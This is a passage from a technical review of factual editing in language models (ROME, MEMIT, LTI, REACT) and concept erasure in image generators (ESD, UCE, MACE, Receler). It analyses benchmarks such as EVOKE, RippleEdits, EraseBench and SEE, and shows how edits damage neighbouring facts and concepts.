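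Fine-tuning a full network usually changes many layers at once. Changing an early layer also changes the keys that reach the later layers, so two inputs that overlapped at the start may not overlap by the end. For one very small step, the counterpart to s(k) is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the weights, that of the target's loss and that of the neighbour's output. But these gradients change with every step. The linear formulas explain why a neighbour is at risk and why listing some neighbours can leave others exposed, but they cannot predict how much a fine-tuned model will change on "taxi" or "bus". Finding that out requires testing the model on those inputs.

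## Editing single facts in language models: overfitting to the edited sentence

When ROME edits the Space Needle's location, it stores a single new value that the model uses for every question about the Space Needle. The edit therefore preserves the opening date only if the new value still encodes it. Gradient descent fits that value almost entirely to one sentence, the one stating the new location. The tests that became standard in 2022 included no questions about other facts about the edited subject.

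### One sentence to learn, three scores to pass

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). An edit replaces the object o with a new one, o∗. ROME looks for the value vector z that minimises

L(z) = −(1/N) Σ log P(o∗ | xⱼ + p) + D

Here p is the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and each xⱼ is a short random passage placed before it. D measures how far z shifts the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a". The first term keeps falling as the new answer becomes more certain, from 0.69 at a probability of 50% to 0.02 at 98%. Only D discourages other changes to the model's predictions about the Space Needle, and it covers a single prompt.

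Other editors also maximise the probability of the new answer after the edited prompt, but they change the weights differently. Plain fine-tuning (FT) updates the weights directly by gradient descent. FT-L does the same but limits how much any single weight can change. MEND trains a second network to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a more local change, and MEMIT spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers.

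Meng and colleagues introduced a dataset called CounterFact along with ROME. It contains 21,919 false statements to which the unedited model gives a low probability, and three scores compare the new object with the old one after each edit:

- Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which P(o∗) > P(o).
- The paraphrase score is the same share for rewordings of the prompt.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about other subjects for which P(o) > P(o∗). These are subjects for which the old object is true, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

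The neighbourhood score was an improvement on the older zsRE test, which checked randomly chosen unrelated facts. On that test, seven editors scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%, so it could hardly detect damage at all. CounterFact separated the editors clearly, as these results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, show:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
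|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| FT | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The test on which ROME appears to have solved the problem covers only the kind of neighbour that ROME protects best. Every neighbourhood prompt keeps the relation and changes the subject, and the subject's key determines where ROME's edit applies.

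The test leaves out effects like the one in an example from the paper. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues count this as good generalisation, but it is also a false claim about a different fact. Whether it counts as damage depends on whether the edit was meant to cover Curie's discoveries.

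### The same subject with a different question

A benchmark called EVOKE, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built from existing editing datasets and new questions, does cover other facts about the edited subject. It has six tasks, illustrated here with an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft:

| Task | Example | Correct answer after the edit |
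|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Paraphrase | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Relation specificity | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Unchanged |
| Subject specificity | When was Microsoft founded? | Unchanged |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | The one Jobs attended |
| Prefix distraction | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Unchanged |

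Steve Jobs is a wrong answer to the last four prompts. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues record the average probability of the edited answer and of the correct answer. For multi-hop questions, they also record the average probability of the original answer, from before the edit. The Answer Modify Score is the share of prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the original one. They use it for efficacy, paraphrase and multi-hop questions.

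Their main measure is the Editing Overfit Score. They describe it as the share of cases in which the model favours the edited answer over the correct one, but their formula counts the cases in which P(correct) > P(edited). The tables follow the formula, so a higher score is better, despite the name. For relation specificity, the score is the same as CounterFact's neighbourhood score.

Zhang and colleagues tested FT, FT-L, MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. For GPT-J, the two editors that change the subject's representation gave these results:

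| Questions | Overfit score, unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Probability of edited answer, unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, other subjects | 84.28 | 79.64 | 82.14 | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% |
| Same subject, other relations | 80.35 | 6.77 | 17.69 | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% |
| Multi-hop | 94.16 | 34.91 | 50.49 | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% |
| Edited sentence placed first | 64.81 | 32.57 | 39.32 | 4.60% | 26.13% | 18.30% |

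CounterFact tests only the first row, where ROME lowers the model's score by less than 5 points. On other questions about the same subject, ROME lowers the score by 74 points, and the model gives the edited answer an average probability of 54%. For example, when asked when Microsoft was founded, the model will probably answer "Steve Jobs".

The overfit score compares only two candidate answers, so the unedited model's score of 80.35 does not mean it answers 80% of the same-subject questions correctly. On average, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 6.95%, which ROME reduces to 1.80%. The jump in the edited answer's probability is better evidence of harm, because that answer was never plausible.

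The first two rows also come from different edits: the same-subject questions belong to 458 edits about popular subjects, and the same-relation questions to the other 1,031. The subjects' popularity may account for some of the difference between the rows, but the pattern recurs in every model tested. In GPT-2 XL, ROME lowers the same-relation score from 79.61 to 77.23 and the same-subject score from 85.59 to 21.83. In Llama-2-7B, the same-relation score falls from 82.92 to 81.11 and the same-subject score from 97.38 to 45.63.

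This also happens in newer models. In *REACT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran EVOKE on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After editing with MEMIT, Llama scored 89.79 on same-relation questions and 21.40 on same-subject questions, while Qwen scored 83.70 and 30.13. They do not report scores for the unedited models, so the exact damage is unknown, but the edited answer had an average probability of 60% in Llama and 43% in Qwen on same-subject questions.

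The other editors fail differently. Fine-tuning damages both kinds of neighbour. In Llama-2-7B, it lowers the same-subject score to 46.07 and the same-relation score to 18.83. FT-L seems harmless to both in GPT-J, with scores of 77.07 and 80.24, but it changes the answer to only 45% of paraphrases, compared with 99% for ROME. An editor that did nothing would match the unedited model on all four overfit tasks, which in GPT-J includes a score of 94.16 on multi-hop questions. Scores on these tasks therefore mean little unless the paraphrase score is also high.

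### Mentioning the edited fact

An edit can change a model's answers about a neighbouring subject only when the prompt also mentions the edited fact. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre in the prompt then led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome.

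To test for this, they built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. If the edit makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model reads that sentence before a prompt about Montesquieu's native language. (EVOKE's preliminary experiment uses a different dataset with almost the same name, CounterFactPlus, which contains multi-hop questions.)

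With the extra sentence, ROME's neighbourhood score in GPT-J drops from 79% to 33%, and MEMIT's from 82% to 40%. The unedited model's score also drops, from 83% to 63%, possibly because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared in the prompt. The edit therefore accounts for only part of ROME's 46-point drop, but the edited model still scores 30 points lower than the unedited one on the same prompts. EVOKE's prefix distraction task copies this design and gives nearly the same result, 64.81 before the edit and 32.57 after it.

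Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted to detect changes to words other than the old and new answers. The Louvre edit made "Vatican" more likely, for example, which a comparison of "Paris" and "Rome" cannot reveal. They therefore measured the divergence between the two models' full predictions for the next word,

Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P∗(w))

where P is the unedited model, P∗ the edited one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Both models read the same prompt, so the measure isolates the difference that the edit makes. In GPT-J, adding the sentence raises the divergence more than tenfold for MEMIT and about fivefold for ROME, but only by about 60% for FT-L. FT-L also has the best neighbourhood score on CounterFact+, at 54%, although MEMIT leads on the original prompts. Its weakness on paraphrases makes that less of a recommendation.

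### Facts that should change as well

Inside neighbours of a fact include more than rewordings. If Prince gains a brother, the brother also gains Prince as a sibling. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects, and their benchmark RippleEdits tests them with six criteria. (RippleBench later applied the idea to unlearning.)

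Four criteria concern facts that should change. Logical generalisation covers consequences of the edit, such as the brother's new sibling. The first kind of composition continues from the new object, as in a question about the profession of Prince's sibling. The second starts from another subject, as in a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Subject aliasing repeats the edited question with another name for the subject, Prince Roger Nelson. The other two criteria concern facts that should stay the same. Preservation checks that Prince keeps the siblings he already had, and relation specificity checks that he keeps his mother. Relation specificity covers other relations of the same subject, which EVOKE calls subject specificity, so the two names are easy to confuse when comparing benchmarks.

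The abstract gives the size of the benchmark as 5,000 edits, but the description of the data counts 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions. Cohen and colleagues score only edits that succeeded and questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. For GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups, the accuracy was:

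| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Composition through the new object | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Composition from another subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Same subject, other relations | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Because of the selection, the unedited model would score 100% on the last row. ROME therefore made the model fail on more than 60% of the tested facts that the edit should have left alone, and this result came out more than a year before EVOKE. The model must produce the answer within 20 generated tokens, which is a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. It handled aliases well, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting.

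*ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging category, which fits the table's results for ROME and MEMIT but not MEND. Difficulty also depends on how popular the subject is. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation is 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on each edit to a popular subject. Even a simple reversal can fail. Meng and colleagues note that editing the model's answer about the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both takes two edits.

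The models can use new facts better than these failures suggest. As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For popular subjects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on logical generalisation was 57.2% with this baseline, compared with 22.0% for ROME, and accuracy on other facts about the same subject was 78.0%, compared with 20.6%. Prompting removes nothing from the model, so it cannot replace erasure, but it gives a reference point for how well a model can use a new fact.

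On EVOKE's multi-hop questions, ROME raises the average probability of the correct new answer in GPT-J from 5% to 18% and lowers that of the old answer from 13% to 4%. But the object inserted by the edit, which is a wrong answer to these questions, gets 41%. In one example, Zhang and colleagues use ROME to edit the model to place the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun in Portugal. Asked for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is located, the edited model answers "Portugal" instead of "Lisbon".

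Edited models also fail in ways other than repeating the edited answer. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits. The model avoided answering in 45% of them, with words such as "unknown", and gave the original answer in another 20.5%. The remaining 34.5% were wrong objects or unrelated text, and the classification does not show how many of these were the edited object.

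### Why the edited answer spreads

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Each edit uses very few examples, all linking one subject and one relation to one answer, so the model can satisfy them by learning to produce "Steve Jobs" whenever "Microsoft" appears. ROME and MEMIT write the answer into the subject's representation, and their errors depend on the subject. Fine-tuning and MEND fit the prompt as a whole, and their errors depend on both the subject and the relation. The methods also differ in other ways, but the comparison agrees with the formula for the rank-one edit, in which every question about a subject gets the same change at the edited layer.

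The edits are also much stronger than they need to be. The overconfidence that Gupta and colleagues found in GPT2-XL appears in all nine of their combinations of editor and model. The edited models assign edited facts a probability of 98% or 99% in three combinations and 65% to 92% in the other six, while the unedited models assign 39% to 52% to facts from their training.

That extra certainty seems to be of little use. With early stopping, efficacy and paraphrase scores after 10,000 edits rose in all six combinations with a Llama model. For AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, in Llama-3-8B, efficacy rose from 73% to 88% and the paraphrase score from 63% to 82%. Weaker individual edits probably interfere less with one another. These gains are not evidence about the EVOKE problem, though, because the neighbourhood score in that study concerns other subjects.

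*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) traces the damage to a later step, attention, through which the end of a prompt draws on earlier words. It finds that specificity failures are closely related to a drift of attention towards the edited subject. When its experiments blocked edits from changing the attention weights, facts that were easy to edit still changed, with satisfactory specificity, but hard ones changed much less often. Hard facts are also more prone to specificity failures under ordinary editing. Editing a hard fact may therefore succeed partly by making the subject dominate the rest of the prompt, which would explain why the question then has so little effect on the answer.

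### Remedies that keep the edit in the weights

If the trouble is overfitting, the usual remedies for overfitting should help. Zhang and colleagues tried four of them.

FT-L is FT with a limit on the size of the weight change. In GPT-J, the limit raises the same-relation score from 9.74 to 80.24 but lowers the paraphrase score from 98% to 45%. Loosening the limit in steps raised both the paraphrase score and the overfitting, and the overfitting was severe by the time the paraphrase score was satisfactory.

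Editing many facts at once with MEMIT made little difference, and performance on paraphrases and most overfit tasks fell slightly as the batch grew. A larger batch has more examples in total but no more for any one fact.

Spreading the edit over more layers helped somewhat. In GPT-J, MEMIT's same-subject score of 17.69 is better than ROME's 6.77, and using more layers within MEMIT also generally helped, though performance on paraphrases was slightly worse. The ranking reverses in Llama-2-7B, where MEMIT scores 23.36 and ROME 45.63, so extra layers evidently aren't enough to make one editor safer than another.

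Adding paraphrases of the edited sentence to MEMIT's optimisation made it worse on every task except paraphrases, presumably because they strengthened the link between Microsoft and Steve Jobs regardless of wording. Adding five true statements about the subject with other relations, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, improved all four overfit tasks. These statements have the same form as the same-subject test questions, so the gain on that task comes partly from training on similar examples. The gains on multi-hop and prefix questions are more convincing evidence that adding neighbouring facts helps.

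Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), needs no extra facts. It uses the "Imagine that" prompt as a teacher: the unedited model reads the new fact in its prompt, and the edited model learns to process the question in the same way without that help. The objective is

L = λ·L_subject + β·L_output + α·L_new

L_subject is the divergence between the two models' representations of the subject at a later layer, and L_output is the divergence between their predictions for the next word. L_new is the familiar penalty for a low probability of the new answer. The second term tempers the third, because it penalises the edited model for being more certain than the model that has just read the fact. In GPT-J, adding LTI to ROME had these effects:

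| Measure | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase score | 15.47 | 99.27 | 96.27 |
| Same subject, overfit score | 80.35 | 6.77 | 28.38 |
| Same subject, probability of edited answer | 0.63% | 54.15% | 10.18% |
| Same subject, probability of correct answer | 6.95% | 1.80% | 3.52% |
| Multi-hop, overfit score | 94.16 | 34.91 | 69.83 |
| Multi-hop, probability of edited answer | 0.27% | 41.03% | 11.12% |

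LTI recovers more than half of the drop in the multi-hop overfit score, while lowering the paraphrase score by 3 points. On questions about the same subject, it removes most of the edited answer's excess probability but recovers only about 29% of the overfit score that ROME lost. The edited answer still beats the correct one on roughly 70% of these questions, because the correct answer has also become less likely. MEMIT with LTI has nearly the same score, at 29.91. Results are better on Llama-2-7B, where LTI raises ROME's score from 45.63 to 57.42, but the unedited model scores 97.38.

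When Zhang and colleagues removed the output term, results fell to about the level of plain ROME, while removing the subject term left part of the benefit. This supports the view that overconfidence is a large part of the problem. The same-subject score may stay low because the teacher and the edited model are both given only the edited question, so the objective doesn't directly protect the founding date. LTI also depends on the unedited model answering according to the fact in its prompt, and Zhang and colleagues designed it for facts that fit the subject–relation–object format.

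### Applying the edit only to some prompts

REACT, the 2025 method of Zhong and colleagues, leaves the model's original weights alone and changes its internal vectors while it processes a prompt. For each fact, the method collects 512 pairs of statements that differ in the old and new objects, and derives from the model's responses to them a direction r that represents the change of belief. A separate classifier then decides whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. If it does, each vector h becomes

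h′ = h + α·sign(h·r)·r

where α is a learned strength. Otherwise h stays as it was. Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier and the rest of the method on CounterFact, then tested them on EVOKE without further training.

In Llama-3.1-8B, REACT scores 98.15 on same-subject questions and 92.16 on same-relation questions, compared with 21.40 and 89.79 for MEMIT. With REACT, the edited answer's average probability on same-subject questions rounds to zero. REACT gives the new answer to 82% of CounterFact's paraphrases, compared with 52% for MEMIT, so failed edits alone don't explain its overfit scores.

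On questions about the edited subject, REACT gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, compared with 56% for GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory and, like REACT, leaves the model's weights unchanged. GRACE responds to only about 1% of paraphrases, so it is probably the closest of the compared methods to an unedited model. On questions about other subjects, both methods score about 17%. REACT therefore appears to suppress some correct knowledge about the edited subject along with the unwanted answer. Zhong and colleagues interpret REACT's moderate probabilities as deliberate caution, but they give no score for the unedited model, so their data cannot rule out damage.

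A reliable classifier may be enough to keep a model up to date, but the problem for erasure is that the old fact remains in the weights, and the original model will answer any inside neighbour that the classifier misses.

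## Erasing concepts from image generators: surviving subtypes and damaged neighbours

Many methods for erasing a concept from an image generator start from a word or short phrase, such as "car" or "Van Gogh", which is even less than the one sentence a fact editor works from. How erasure affects taxis, buses and other painters depends on how much the model's responses to prompts for them overlap with its response to the target phrase, and on what else the training objective includes.

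### How a prompt steers a picture

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture x. It can do this with a prompt c, giving ε(x, c), or with an empty prompt, giving ε(x). The difference between the two is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Generators exaggerate this pull by a guidance factor g:

ε_used = ε(x) + g·(ε(x, c) − ε(x))

ESD reverses the pull. If ε₀ denotes the frozen copy of the model, the edited model learns to predict this value for the target phrase c:

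ε_target = ε₀(x) − η·(ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x))

Training then minimises the squared distance between ε(x, c) and ε_target.

Suppose one number in the model's prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.6 with the prompt "car". With a guidance factor of 7.5, the unedited model uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. With η at 1, the edited model learns to predict −0.2 for "car", which guidance turns into 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.4 = −2.8, so the prompt now pushes the picture away from cars. If training on "car" also lowers the prediction for "taxi" from 0.6 to 0.3, the guidance term for "taxi" shrinks from 3 to 0.75 but stays positive, so the model may still draw taxis.

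ESD's objective includes the target phrase and the empty prompt, but no term for other concepts such as "taxi" or "bus". Those concepts are protected only indirectly, by the number of training steps and the choice of weights to train. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes ESD as prone to over-erasure. ESD is also slow, because the generator has to run part of the way at every training step to produce the unfinished picture that the step needs.

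### Training against prompts that bring the concept back

Some later methods add adversarial training. They search for inputs that make the edited model produce the target again, then train the model further to suppress those inputs. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, compare two such methods with ESD, UCE and MACE.

AdvUnlearn combines the search with ESD's objective. It also penalises changes to the model's responses to a retain set of general captions, which excludes anything relevant to the target. Receler inserts small "eraser" layers after each cross-attention layer. It uses the model's attention to find the target in the picture and penalises any effect the erasers have elsewhere.

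MACE is designed to remove many concepts at once. It combines a closed-form edit like UCE's with a small trained module for each concept, which weakens the model's attention to that concept. It does not use adversarial training. To spare other concepts, it trains mostly on late denoising steps, when the picture has taken shape.

| Method | Inputs it suppresses | Explicit protection |
|---|---|---|
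| ESD | The target phrase | None |
| AdvUnlearn | The target phrase and the prompts that the search finds | General captions unrelated to the target |
| Receler | The target phrase and the prompts that the search finds | Parts of the picture away from the target |
| MACE | The target phrase | A preference for late denoising steps |

Receler's penalty can protect a tree next to the car, but not a bus in a different picture. AdvUnlearn's captions may include a bus, but they were not chosen for closeness to the target. Adversarial training therefore extends suppression to more inputs without equally extending protection to nearby concepts.

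### What the usual tests miss

Saha and colleagues trace the usual evaluation to the original ESD experiments, which measured accuracy on the erased class, accuracy on the other classes in a set of ten objects, and general image quality. Researchers then used the same evaluation for later methods. The objects often include church, garbage truck, parachute and tench (a freshwater fish), no two of which are neighbours. Many evaluations add a set of everyday captions, most of them unrelated to the target.

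In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that shows what such tests overlook. They erased six concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 15 existing methods and one of their own. They then used a CLIP score to measure how well the edited models' pictures matched 200 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For several methods, they also tested five other painters (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol) and five objects (apple, cup, sofa, bicycle and dog). They don't name the target in that second test, but the existing methods' erasure rates match those for Van Gogh.

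| Method | Van Gogh's style absent | CLIP score on captions | Other painters' styles absent | Objects absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 25.75 | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| UCE | 43.5% | 26.22 | 12.8% | 1.1% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 26.01 | 39.2% | 0.9% |
| ESD | 90.0% | 25.20 | 37.0% | 0.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 25.75 | 27.2% | 0.7% |
| SAeUron | 100.0% | 12.83 | 54.6% | 100.0% |

AdvUnlearn has the same caption score as the unedited model and produces the unrelated objects at least as often, but it fails to produce the other painters' styles four times as often. Its retain set consists of COCO captions by default, so the caption test resembles its training data. ConceptPrune, which deletes individual weights, scores slightly better on captions than the unedited model but fails to produce the other painters' styles in 39% of pictures. An evaluation using only captions and unrelated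 objects would have shown no damage from either method.

SAeUron fails in a much cruder way. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, to find and suppress those associated with the target. Across all six concepts, the target was absent from 100% of its pictures, the best possible score, but the average caption score fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The edited model could no longer draw an apple or a dog on request. Li and colleagues ran SAeUron as a competitor to their own method, and a failure this complete could come from how they set it up. The result is better evidence of a flaw in the target score than of one in SAeUron, because the score cannot distinguish a model that has lost only Van Gogh from one that has lost everything.

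The style classifier also overstates how well the edited models preserve other painters' styles. It counts a style as present if the correct label is among its top ten predictions. By that standard, it detected the other painters' styles in 45% of SAeUron's pictures, although these barely matched their prompts.

### Similar painters and similar animals

Amara and colleagues built a benchmark, EraseBench, to test how erasing a concept affects its neighbours. They used a language model to generate paraphrases and similar concepts for each target, and people then checked the list and removed concepts that image generators drew poorly. The benchmark has over 100 concepts in four groups: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Degas and Cassatt), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy) and things people name in pairs (lock and key). Each concept has more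 than ten prompts, and each edited version of Stable Diffusion made ten pictures per prompt.

CLIP acts as the detector and assigns each picture to the best-matching label. EraseBench has three scores, all percentages:

- Efficacy (E) is how often CLIP still finds the target when the prompt names it. Lower is better.
- Generality (G) is the same for paraphrases, which are inside neighbours. Lower is better.
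- Sensitivity (S) is how often CLIP finds a similar concept when the prompt asks for it. These are outside neighbours, and higher is better.

For artists, a paraphrase describes the style without the name. Van Gogh's mentions Post-Impressionism, swirling brushstrokes and vibrant colours. One could argue that such a description also fits other painters, so the boundary is less certain here than for "cat" and "kitten". The averages over 15 artists were:

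| Method | Target (E) | Descriptions (G) | Similar artists (S) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.3 | 80.7 | 69.0 | 29.29 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 | 47.74 |
| UCE | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 60.01 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 | 41.04 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 36.7 | 49.2 | 61.66 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 37.4 | 27.4 | 47.75 |

Receler has the best target score and does the most damage. After its edits, CLIP recognises similar artists only a third as often as before. UCE and MACE have the two worst target scores but the highest harmonic means.

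The paper does not print its formula for the harmonic mean, but this one reproduces the table:

H = 3 / (1/(100 − E) + 1/(100 − G) + 1/S)

For Receler, the harmonic mean is 3 / (1/91.3 + 1/54.7 + 1/22.8) = 3 / (0.0110 + 0.0183 + 0.0439), or about 41. (The one exception is AdvUnlearn, for which the formula gives 46.75.) The low sensitivity, 22.8, contributes 60% of the denominator. With an ordinary average, Receler would score 56.3, ahead of ESD at 54.4.

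The harmonic mean also weights suppression against damage, and the weighting varies with the scores. For Receler, one more point of sensitivity improves the mean about 16 times as much as one more point of target suppression, because (91.3/22.8)² is about 16. That weighting may suit someone removing a painter's style, but someone removing illegal imagery might prefer Receler despite its rank. The difference between MACE and UCE is too small to rank one above the other, since each of their scores has a margin of roughly 4 or 5 points.

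The ranking changes completely for objects that look alike. Receler has the highest harmonic mean, 77.58, and UCE the lowest, 49.32. UCE still draws the target in 42% of pictures, and in 68% when the prompt paraphrases it. For Receler, these rates are 8% and 20%, and its sensitivity of 65.4 is similar to that of ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn. But among members of the same category, Receler's sensitivity is only 36.7, compared with 92.1 for the unedited model, and MACE is again well ahead. The damage a method does evidently depends on the kind of concept, so results for animals don't reliably predict results for painters.

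Averages also hide how differently two edits can fail on the same target. These are the percentages of pictures in which CLIP found the requested animal or object after each method erased "cat":

| Prompt | Unedited | UCE | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (target) | 100 | 47 | 5 | 19 |
| Kitten | 100 | 73 | 2 | 87 |
| Tabby | 99 | 56 | 5 | 19 |
| British shorthair | 90 | 64 | 14 | 37 |
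| Lynx | 94 | 69 | 12 | 74 |
| Tiger | 100 | 90 | 27 | 99 |
| Panther | 84 | 68 | 15 | 77 |
| House | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Receler erases every kind of cat, but also most big cats. AdvUnlearn preserves tigers but fails to erase kittens, so its adversarial search seems to have missed one of the most obvious synonyms for "cat". UCE has both problems to some degree. All three score 100% on the two unrelated concepts in the test, houses and hot air balloons.

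Amara and colleagues also used a vision-language model to answer questions about whether each picture of a non-erased concept matched its prompt. The average score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. Eleven people compared pairs of pictures from the original model and the UCE version, and judged the original's pictures to be better and less distorted. CLIP can therefore still recognise a lynx in a picture whose quality has fallen, so sensitivity understates the damage.

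CLIP can also make an edit look worse than it is. It labelled only 53% of the unedited model's pictures for "seal" as seals, but 68% after ESD erased the concept and 74% after UCE did. Recognition of "fur seal" and "harbor seal" fell after the same edits. Erasure is unlikely to have made the model better at drawing seals. The labels overlapped and CLIP could assign only one to each picture, so it may have labelled many of the original pictures as a particular species.

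### Distance from the target

Because EraseBench picks a few neighbours for each target, it can't show how the effects change with distance. SEE, the benchmark that Saha and colleagues built from their prompts about objects of different sizes, colours and materials, is better suited to that. They applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, including RECE, a repeated version of UCE, and SPM, which adds small adapters to the model. Each edited model produced four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 in all. With CLIP as the detector, the averages were:

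| Measure | Unedited | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPM | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts to erase, still recognised | 92.7% | 30.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 32.8% | 24.7% |
| Concepts to keep, recognised | 92.2% | 66.9% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 54.9% |

Three other detectors, all of which answer yes-or-no questions about the pictures, agreed with CLIP to within 3 points.

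Erasure weakens as the prompt moves away from the target phrase, so a model that no longer draws "a bird" may still draw a red bird. Damage to the concepts that should stay is worst close to the target. After erasing "blue couch", all the methods lost the blue chair. The overlap formulas for simple weight edits predict both effects, because adding words to a prompt reduces its overlap with the bare target, and a close neighbour overlaps with the target more than a distant one.

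A good score on the erased concept can hide damage to its neighbours. CLIP recognised cups in 92% of the unedited model's pictures, and in only 8% to 10% after each of four methods was used to erase "cup". The same edits also reduced recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

The average for concepts to keep is surprisingly low. Since nearly all of the prompts in this set are far from any given target, an average of 55% means that erasing "car" must also damage many images of forks and handbags. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, in which houses, apples and bicycles were almost unaffected. The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which the unedited model drew the concept five times out of five, and such prompts probably still work after a good deal of damage to the model. This set includes harder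 prompts, such as "a small green rubber fork". The increase in damage near the target is better supported than the overall level of damage, because the results for tigers and painters show the same pattern.

Targets also differ greatly in how hard they are to erase. RECE's survival rate averages 23%, but it is 68% for car, 72% for couch and 73% for teddy bear. Fork, bed and toaster count as the easiest to erase, but the unedited model produced a recognisable fork for only 37% of the fork prompts. UCE reduced this to 9.5%, about a quarter of the original rate, and reduced cars from 95% to 34.5%, about a third. When survival is measured relative to the unedited model's rate, UCE's gap between easy and hard targets is much smaller than in the raw scores.

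### Erasing a category and keeping its members

Someone who erases "vehicle" would expect cars and bicycles to disappear too. Saha and colleagues tested this by erasing each of their 11 categories and prompting the model for members of that category, with and without attributes. They then checked whether CLIP still assigned the pictures to the category.

| Erased category | Unedited | Range across the six edited models |
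|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

All six methods leave the rate above 80% in 7 of the 11 categories: vehicle, animal, food, furniture, outdoor objects, sports equipment and appliances. (The paper's text gives this number as eight in one place and six in another.) No method lowers the rate by more than 8 points in any of the seven, so erasing the category's name has almost no effect on its members.

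The two categories with the largest drops, "kitchen" and "indoor", are hard to interpret because they name places rather than kinds of object. Teddy bears belong to "indoor" in SEE, for example, but it is not obvious that erasing "indoor" should remove them. The results for vehicles and animals are more informative because those categories have clear members, which a person would expect to be erased too.

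One remedy is to target the members as well. Saha and colleagues tested this for single objects by erasing "couch" and all 63 of its variants, from "small couch" to "large blue metallic couch", either in one edit or one after another. The models still drew couches after the single edit. Erasing the variants one at a time suppressed couches much more effectively, although models edited with RECE and MACE still produced things resembling them.

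The comparison covers only the concepts to be erased, so any damage to chairs and beds is unknown. It also tests the same variants that the edits target, so a model could pass and still draw a sofa or a chaise longue.

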